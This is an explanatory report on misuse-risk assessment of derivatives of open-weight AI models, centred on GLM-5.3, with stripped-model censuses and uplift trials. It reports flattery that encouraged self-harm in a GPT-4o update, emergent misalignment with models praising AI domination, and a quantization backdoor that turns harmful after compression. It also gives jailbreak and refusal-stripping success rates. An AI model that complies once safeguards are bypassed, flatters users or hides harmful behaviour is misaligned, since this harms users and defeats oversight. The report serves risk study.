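# Who assesses misuse risk in fine-tuned derivatives of open-weight models

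## Open-weight models, their derivatives, and what a misuse assessment is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People often retrain these models for a new language or a particular trade, merge several into one, shrink them to fit on a laptop, or remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. A model made from the weights of an existing one is called a derivative. Developers and government institutes now test some of the leading open-weight models for how much they could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. Derivatives rarely get such tests, and it is far from settled who should run them.

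The Chinese company Z.ai released the 320 billion parameters of its language model GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify them and pass the result on. On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a rival American developer, reported further tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

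If someone downloads GLM-5.3, trains it a little further on security material and uploads the result under another name, they don't have to tell Z.ai, CAISI or Anthropic, all of which tested only the model Z.ai released. The new model may be better or worse at hacking than the original, or equally capable but more willing to help, and no one has measured which.

### Weights and the ways people change them

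A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set them by training the model, which means running huge numbers of examples through it and adjusting the weights along the way. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually far less than the original run used. A 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data lacked. Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that users load on top of them.

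Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one and needs no new data. For example, someone might merge a model that is good at Japanese with one that is good at writing code, hoping to get a model that is good at both.

Compression makes the model file smaller. Quantization, the usual form, stores each weight as a less precise number, so a model too big for a desktop computer may fit on one. Pruning deletes some of the weights.

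Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some sit around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave these out. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. People can undo that training "quickly and cheaply", according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. A derivative whose refusals someone has deliberately removed is a stripped model. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on a single hosting platform.

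Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, keeps a family tree for each base model and sorts its derivatives into finetunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. Researchers rely on the counts of these derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety patches for fine-tuned models, used them to choose which base models to examine. The labels show how someone made a derivative but not what it can do.

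### The parties between the developer and the user

Six kinds of party handle an open-weight model:

- The original developer trains the model and releases it first. For GLM-5.3 this is Z.ai.
- A modifier changes the weights of a released model. It may be a company adapting a model for hospitals or one person with a rented graphics processor.
- A redistributor converts or copies an existing derivative so that it runs on other hardware, without changing what its maker trained it to do.
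- A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, stores models and lets the public download them.
- An inference provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, so that customers never need to handle the weights.
- The user asks the questions.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company may fine-tune a model, publish the weights and also sell access to it. More often, the roles are filled by people who have never met. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often in different countries, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a harm. The many stages also give one careless or malicious party more chances to introduce a fault that every later developer and user inherits.

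### Capability, willingness and uplift

A tester who confuses a model's capability (what it can do when it tries) with its willingness (whether it complies with a harmful request) can get a badly wrong answer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, mainly in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program functions from the finished product. When the testers repeated the refused tasks a few times, the model did them. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded unwillingness as lack of skill.

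The distinction between willingness and capability matters for derivatives because stripping a model's safeguards mainly affects its willingness, while fine-tuning on specialist material may add capability. A stripped model can therefore give shocking answers without being any more capable than its parent, and a well-behaved derivative can be more capable than the stripped one.

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could get without it. It depends on the person as much as on the model. For example, a working virologist may gain little from answers that would save a beginner months.

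Marginal risk is similarly comparative: it is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. NTIA compared open weights with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with open weights already in circulation. For a derivative, the last comparison is the most demanding, because the parent is usually already public and a modifier can always say that the harm was available before. NTIA cautioned against this kind of reasoning, adding that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

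### What testers do

A misuse assessment is a structured test of how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. Testers in both biology and cybersecurity use four methods, which become slower and more expensive as they get closer to real-world conditions.

The quickest misuse assessment is a knowledge test, a set of questions with answers that a specialist has checked. Biology questions might ask why a laboratory procedure failed or which step in a protocol matters most, while cybersecurity questions might ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Anyone with the question set and a machine that can run the model can get a score the same day. The score measures the model's knowledge but gives little evidence of whether a person could act on it.

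In practical tasks, the model has to do the work itself. AISI uses two kinds for cyber. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, and AISI grades them by the experience a human would need. Of the 70 tasks behind its July comparison, 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each. The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network in which experts have planted vulnerabilities. One range reproduces a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model works alone, and testers average the number of steps it completes over ten runs. The ranges have no active defenders, so a good result does not carry over directly to a well-guarded company.

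Running such a test costs little. A full-length run on the range cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Ten runs of GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500, which a hobbyist could pay. The range itself is scarce, as are people who can build one and interpret the results. Tests on real software cost more per attempt. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 work from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

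Biology has no easy equivalent of the cyber range. A computer can check whether a model has designed a plausible DNA sequence or planned an experiment in a sensible order. Only laboratory work can show whether the experiment succeeds, and no responsible laboratory will make a dangerous pathogen to find out. Testers instead use harmless organisms that are handled in similar ways, and then have to argue about how well the results apply to dangerous ones.

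In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, spending days or weeks trying to get useful help from the model and then judging how good that help was. This catches things that no one thought to put in a question set. However, it depends on the judgement of a few people, and few people know both how weapons programmes fail and how to get the best out of a language model.

The most direct measure of uplift is a randomised trial. Organisers randomly assign participants to two groups and set both the same task. One group has ordinary resources such as the internet, and the other has those resources plus the model. The uplift is the difference in success between the groups. With a few dozen participants, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance, so a null result from a small trial is weak evidence that the model provides no uplift.

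| Method | Expertise | Equipment | Legal cover | Money and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Specialists to write the questions, almost none to run them | A machine that can run the model | Little, unless the questions are themselves sensitive | Hours, once the questions exist |
| Practical task | Security engineers; biologists who can grade a plan | An isolated network, or a laboratory | Permission from the owner of any real system; a plan for reporting flaws to the software's maker | About $1 to $1,000 a run in the cyber cases above, plus the cost of building the test |
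| Expert red-teaming | Experienced attackers, virologists, weapons specialists | Secure storage for what they find | Clear authority to draw out and keep hazardous information | Weeks of specialists' pay |
| Trial with and without the model | Trial design and statistics, with supervisors from the field | A workplace for every participant | Ethics review, and biosafety approval for laboratory work | Months, and the largest budget of the four |

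All four can mislead if the tester makes too little effort. AISI thinks its July results slightly understate what the open models could do, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. With open weights, an attacker may retrain the model first, so the institute's 2025 overview also asks for worst-case testing, in which the tester does that retraining before measuring.

### Who can test, watch and withdraw

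With a closed model, one company holds the weights and everyone else uses the model through that company's website or programming interface. The company can test the model before release, look for misuse afterwards, ban a customer, quickly add a filter or take the model down. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work.

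Once a model's weights are released, the powers that a closed developer holds together are split among different parties, and some are lost. The original developer can test the model before release but cannot see what happens to it afterward. A hosting platform can delete a model's page, which slows the spread but does not end it, because people who already have the file can share it by other means. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released one of its models through a peer-to-peer network that no single party controls. An inference provider can monitor only its own customers, and no one can monitor a model that runs on a private machine.

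A very large model needs data-centre hardware, and NTIA expects that large or heavily used models will more often run on commercial infrastructure, where a provider can receive a legal demand to stop. When someone runs a compressed model on a laptop, there is no such provider.

Open release gives outsiders more ability to assess a model than closed release does. Anthropic could examine a competitor's model because the weights were public. Outsiders can also retrain an open model to see how dangerous it can become, or study its internals, while most outside testers of a closed model can only send it questions. In principle, a great many people could assess a derivative, but far fewer have the expertise, equipment and legal protection listed in the table above.

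### How far open models trail closed ones

The misuse risk of a derivative depends on how capable its base model is, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models are very capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model (Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and they exclude companies' unreleased models.

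The lag in cyber skills looks somewhat longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the small difference between their estimates does not mean that the gap widened over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in cyber skills than in overall ability for that model, which matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber and one from six months earlier overall.

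None of these measurements isolates biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber figure to other fields. In cyber, AISI treats the lag as a few months for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the flaws those models find, before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. Someone who modifies a leading open model starts with skills that only closed models had earlier in the same year.

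## When a changed model needs its own assessment

Someone who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and uploads the result without testing it can defend the decision by arguing that testers have already measured the original model at its most dangerous, and that the fine-tuning added no capability beyond what they measured. If both claims are true, a new misuse assessment would find nothing new, and the original model's assessment also applies to the derivative.

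The conclusion is probably right for many derivatives. A model trained to write product descriptions in Portuguese, for example, is unlikely to contain more virology knowledge than its parent model. But the modifier relies on other people's testing for the first premise and often guesses at the second.

### What the original's testers must have done

In worst-case testing, testers retrain the model before measuring it so that the results reflect a model that agrees to everything. A derivative that only refuses less is therefore no more dangerous than the model they measured. But if they tested the model only as the developer shipped it, some of the recorded failures may have been refusals, as nearly happened when AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro. A derivative that refuses less could then score higher than the published result.

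Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 and strengthening its safeguards before releasing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Stronger refusals make the model safer while people run it unchanged, but they don't support the inheritance argument, because the next person to modify the model can remove them. Z.ai's testing could support the argument, but only if the testers removed or bypassed the refusals first.

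An assessment also applies only to the field it covers. CAISI's September report on GLM-5.3 covered cyber capabilities, so a modifier who trains the model on virology papers cannot rely on that report for biological risk.

Even within one field, it can be hard to say what baseline score a derivative inherits from its parent. ExploitBench asks a model to build complete exploits for known bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic counted 50 successes by GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, or 12%. CAISI gave the same model 61.1% on the same benchmark. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a Dutch blogger's article on the Anthropic study, explains that the scores differ because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits. A modifier whose fine-tune of GLM-5.3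 scores 30% cannot tell whether it outperforms the original without knowing how each tester counted.

### Four kinds of change

Whether a derivative can inherit its parent's assessment depends on what the modifier did to it.

| Change | Capability | Willingness | What the original's testers must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Same or slightly lower | Usually about the same | Tested the full-size model properly |
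| Stripped model | About the same | Much higher | Tested the original with its refusals out of the way |
| Merge of two models | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | Tested both parents, which still leaves the combination untested |
| Fine-tune on specialist biology or hacking data | May rise in that specialty | May rise, even if the modifier didn't intend it | Trained the original on similar data before measuring it |

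Compressing a model discards information, so it rarely makes the model more capable. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that language models stored at 4 bits per weight kept the original models' scores on a range of safety and reliability tests. Pruning half the weights, or reducing precision to 3 bits, made the scores clearly worse.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed an exception, in which someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full size but harmfully once a user compresses it by a standard method. A redistributor who compresses such a model in good faith would publish a harmful version, and a test of the full-size model could have missed the problem.

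Compression can also raise misuse risk while lowering capability, because more people can run the smaller model, and a capability test would not measure that change in access. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. A copy small enough for a private workstation would run without a provider who could cut off its users.

Anthropic made a stripped version of GLM-5.3 to measure the effect of stripping. The unmodified model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the stripped version refused between 2% and 12%, depending on the test. Performance on science questions did not drop. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that a practiced team could do it for about $1,200.

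This is fairly good evidence that stripping out refusals changes a model's willingness but not its capability, although science questions are only a rough proxy for the skills that matter in an attack. It supports the inheritance argument as long as the original model's testers had already accounted for refusals. If they hadn't, the stripped model has no relevant assessment to inherit. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release.

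A merged model combines two or more parents, and even if each parent has been assessed, those assessments don't cover the combination. If one parent is good at finding flaws in code and the other at completing long tasks, a merge that keeps both skills could be better at hacking than either. The merge could just as easily be worse than both, and the modifier can't reliably predict which.

A merged model can also inherit a parent's tendency to comply with harmful requests. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. So if a modifier merges in a model because it writes good fiction, and that model's refusals have been removed, the merged model may also fail to refuse. Neither parent's report would show this, and because merging needs no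 new data, outsiders have no training set to inspect.

**Specialist fine-tunes.** The second premise is weakest here, because these fine-tunes are meant to add capability. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to take full control of a program's execution in open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. The two models may differ in ways other than this training, and Z.ai has more computing power and security data than most modifiers. Still, a modifier who trains an open model on hacking exercises is doing what Z.ai did, with the same aim but on a smaller scale.

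The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency advising British organisations on digital security, judged in a forecast covering the period to 2027 that most of the less advanced threat groups would almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It also thought that releasing capable open models probably makes it easier to build narrow AI tools for attack and defence.

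The original model's assessment covers a specialist fine-tune only if the testers trained the model on comparable data and measured it afterwards. Even then, the assessment is limited by the quality of the testers' data, because a modifier with better laboratory protocols or hacking exercises can produce a more capable model than the testers did.

### Refusals that weaken by accident

Most modifiers have no interest in weapons or hacking, but they may still weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) examined what happens when users fine-tune models that the developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. It covered Meta's Llama, whose weights were public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Training on ordinary, widely used datasets with nothing harmful in them still made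 the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than that of deliberately harmful training.

Later work found odder side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the resulting models also gave malicious advice and praised the domination of humans by AI in conversations unrelated to programming. This matters for anyone who fine-tunes on security material, which naturally contains a lot of flawed code. However, the effect depended on the purpose of the code, and it went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

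A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge summaries may therefore end up with a derivative that knows no more about pathogens than the original but refuses fewer questions about them. Whether it needs a new assessment depends on how testers assessed the original. If they assumed the model would answer every question, their assessment already covers the hospital's version. If the developer's safety case depended on refusals, someone needs to check that the derivative still refuses those questions.

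### Marginal risk and its baselines

A derivative can be more capable or more willing than its parent and still add little danger, if anyone who wants the same help can get it elsewhere. Marginal risk expresses this as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the derivative available − expected harm without it

The baseline is everything else people could use instead, and it is the same on both sides of the subtraction. The result depends heavily on what the baseline includes. In an invented example, 100 novices attempt a harmful task. 5 succeed with web search alone, 8 succeed when they also have the unmodified original, and 9 succeed with a stripped copy. The stripped copy adds 4 successes compared with web search, 1 compared with the original, and none if somebody else has already uploaded an equally good stripped copy.

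A government that wants to know the risk from a whole family of models should compare the family with web search. Comparing a derivative with its unmodified original isolates the effect of the modifier's changes, so it is a fairer test of the modifier's conduct. Comparing the derivative with every other open model in circulation shows what would change if this one copy disappeared, but it makes later releases look less risky because similar models are already available.

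Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one unnoticed. Suppose ten modifiers in a row each fine-tune the previous one's model, and each version adds half a success per 100 novices. No version is alarming compared with its immediate parent, but the last adds five successes per 100 novices compared with the original. To catch this, someone would have to compare each version with the original or with a fixed level of capability.

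The baseline set by other open models also rises quickly. If a specialist fine-tune made an open model as capable as the best closed ones on cyber, it would be ahead of other open models for perhaps half a year, assuming the lag AISI measured in July held. Its marginal risk would then mostly be that harm arrives earlier, which can still be serious if defenders needed those months.

Two publications from 2024 gave this way of thinking its present form. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for anyone who says that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

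1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) checked existing studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse against a risk assessment framework and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. NTIA's report the same year advised the US government to monitor open models and collect evidence, but not to restrict them for the time being.

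For a derivative, the second step has to include the parent model, and it becomes most of the work. The 2024 finding that open models had not been shown to add much misuse risk was also about much weaker models. Both publications came out about two years before Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Fasano and colleagues describe as the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

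### GLM-5.3 and its stripped copies

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, which makes it a natural comparison for an open model such as GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the test of seizing control of a program, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 4%.

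An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention over a day. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

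These results are for a model and a skilled researcher working together, and they differ from what a beginner could do. They still show that GLM-5.3 itself added something beyond earlier open models. Its derivatives have to be compared with GLM-5.3, and safeguards matter more for them.

In a simulated world, Anthropic tried three techniques for getting past those safeguards, 50 times per variant. The model complied 64% and 92% of the time with the two techniques that leave the weights alone, and the stripped version complied 100% of the time. A user who knows the better of the first two techniques therefore gains only eight percentage points from stripping the model, or about four more successes in 50 attempts.

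Repeated attempts narrow the gap further. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, a user who tried three times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, but the user of an open model can keep trying without anyone closing their account.

Stripping refusals from a model makes more difference to unskilled users who simply ask for what they want. The unmodified model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, so these users would get an answer less than 10% of the time, compared with roughly 90% from the stripped copy. Stripping may also matter for long automated jobs. A model that refused at random on 1 step in 50 would get through a 32-step attack without interruption only about half the time, so a model that never refused would need less supervision.

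Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards seems to add little risk, because they were weak to begin with. The safeguards of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, were also weak. CAISI found in July that they allowed the model to help develop exploits. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers discussing how easily they could misuse the unmodified model.

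The result would be different for a more resistant model. If its refusals held up against every technique short of editing the weights, the unmodified model would almost never help an attacker, while a copy with the refusals stripped out almost always would. Nearly all the misuse risk from the model and its derivatives would then come from the stripped copies. Training better refusals into an open model makes the original safer and so widens the difference in risk between it and a stripped copy. An assessment of such a model with its refusals intact would be the least informative about its derivatives.

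Anthropic contrasts GLM-5.3 with its own safeguarded Claude models, on which the same attacks did not succeed, but the comparison is uneven. Vonk explains that Anthropic tried the weaker of the two ordinary techniques on Claude, which refused. Claude's API does not permit the other, and stripping is impossible without the weights. Two of the three results therefore reflect how Anthropic distributes Claude and don't show how well its trained refusals would survive if its weights were public.

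Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. It doesn't release its own models' weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival, and its study ends with a request that governments test that model's successors. This is a reason to look for confirmation, and CAISI, which sells no models, provides some. It also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in cyber capability, though it put the model about four months behind the best American ones. No such confirmation is available for the percentages on safeguards, although other researchers can download the weights and repeat the tests.

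### Whether attackers are using these models

A week after Anthropic's study, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, replied in his newsletter Interconnects with a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article about the dispute (Blanco, 2026).

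Lambert has a point about the most alarming predictions. If a model this capable made serious attacks easy for almost anyone, some sign of it might have appeared by early October. But five or six weeks is a short time. Intruders can stay hidden for months, victims often keep quiet, and investigators who find an intrusion can see what the attacker did to the network but usually not which model planned it. One would therefore expect a lack of public attributions whether there had been few attacks or a fair number that nobody had traced.

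The British evidence from November doesn't clearly support either side. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of the month officials pointed to a surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used automated hacking software designed for legitimate security testing. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resale of access to closed ones.

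The two statements can both be true. The number of newly discovered flaws that criminals exploit could stay flat while AI-assisted attacks on old flaws increased, and all the attacks the NCSC described used old flaws. The agency said the tools gave attackers no new capability. The attackers' advantage was in speed, thoroughness and cost, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This agrees with the agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without much changing what they want.

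Some of the targets were still serious. Attackers reportedly used one of these software packages in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

So by late November it had become harder to call misuse hypothetical. But Martin's account of the NCSC's findings does not attribute the rise to GLM-5.3. It lists open models alongside illegally resold access to closed ones without giving the share of either, and it does not distinguish unmodified open models from derivatives. To estimate the marginal risk of stripped models, an assessor would need to know how many of the attackers used one and whether the original would have worked just as well.

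### What a trial with novices found in biology

In biology, a randomised trial can directly test whether a model helps more than web search does. The best public evidence of this kind comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off.

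For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

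The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The models made no detectable difference on this measure.

With so few successes, however, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's statistical test. The result is compatible both with the models having cut the success rate by three quarters and with their having more than doubled it.

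The AI group tended to do better on the less demanding measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the fact, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

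The models were weakest on DNA assembly, where they often proposed incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that AI would have made a difference.

The trial bears on derivatives only indirectly, since all the models in it were closed. The classifiers were off and participants were making a harmless virus, so refusals can't have held them back much. The result is therefore a fair guide to what a stripped model of about the same ability might have given a novice in 2025, which is perhaps a modest advantage over web search. The trial didn't measure what specialist training would add, and training on DNA assembly might help with the step that went badly. Given the short lag that Raschka measured, the best open-weight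 models of December 2026 are also far ahead of anything the participants used.

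## Who modifies models, and what they are able to assess

People who publish modified models rarely have a laboratory and participants like those in Hong and colleagues' trial. Most seem to work alone or in small teams, and most of those who remove refusals have published only one such model. The most detailed count of them is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census 10a Labs published in September 2026.

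### How many stripped models there are

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then sorted them and discarded 30% as false hits. That left 3,471 original releases of models stripped of safeguards, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 data sets for harmful training.

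At least 1,055 producers made the original stripped models, and 61% of them published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three redistributors making 52% of the copies. Most redistributors don't strip models themselves. Some take requests from the public and convert models with partly automated software. For one of the three, stripped models are incidental. It has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and nobody working at that rate can know what each one can do.

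In the 22 months before the release of a tool that automates the removal of refusals, producers published about 89 original stripped models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Producers used it to make 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made by other methods, still well above 89. However, a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made, and some of those may have come from the tool too.

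The census has other weaknesses. GPT-5 sorted the models in a single pass, no human checked the results, and 10a Labs did not measure how many stripped models the census missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly included. A keyword search also misses stripped models that aren't advertised as such. The total is also a poor measure of danger, because about 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card and a small fraction of GLM-5.3's size.

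On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed 411 (25%) as malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common kind of application, at 37%.

### Why other counts differ

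Two earlier studies reached quite different totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for a similar list of words, including "roleplay", and filtered the results by their technical descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a classifier to infer whether each of 17,104 models had safeguards, using details such as its parent model and training data. For example, if a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a parent that has none and training data full of harmful content, the model probably has none either.

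| Study | Cut-off | Total | What the total contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and data sets, counted separately |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies together, with some role-play models |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals and copies, with some models that nobody ever trained to refuse |

The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Of the models Lin and colleagues found, 8,647 are compressed copies. Without them the total is about 2,950, close to the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs census, although that census runs eight months later. Lin and colleagues also included base models that never had safety training and so are not stripped models. One of these had almost 20 million downloads.

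Lin and colleagues compared their classifier with two simpler methods on models whose status they already knew. Keyword matching classified 74% of the models correctly, asking a language model to read the description classified 85% correctly, and their own classifier reached 99%. 10a Labs combined the two simpler methods and used a stronger language model, so its error rate is probably lower than the 74% and 85% figures suggest, but nobody has measured it.

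Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, reported over 6,000 models on Hugging Face made by one popular removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

None of these counts comes from testing every model. Lin and colleagues noted that Hugging Face held 700,000 language models in June 2024 and that each would take at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, installing them all on one machine would take about 13 years. They tested 84 of the models they had identified as lacking safeguards and found that these answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. Both studies measured how often models complied, not how much their answers would help someone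 make a weapon or break into a network.

A derivative's label can mislead even about whether the model will comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, two researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) tested public derivatives of a small Llama model. One derivative, which its maker had trained on a content-safety data set, scored 14 points worse than Meta's refusal-trained version on harmful requests and 30 points worse on cyber misuse. Another, whose maker had openly removed its refusal behavior, scored only 2 points worse than Meta's version on harmful requests and slightly better on cyber misuse. The researchers instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may have improved the second derivative's scores. Still, a keyword search would have flagged only the second derivative.

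### What modifiers want and what they test

**Hobbyists** appear to make up most of the producers, judging by account names. Their stated purposes have little to do with weapons. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for sexual or other adult role-play and 413 advertised for offensive cybersecurity. Some hobbyists also object in principle to companies deciding what a model may say. The developer of one automated removal tool complained to NPR of a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", according to Michigan Public.

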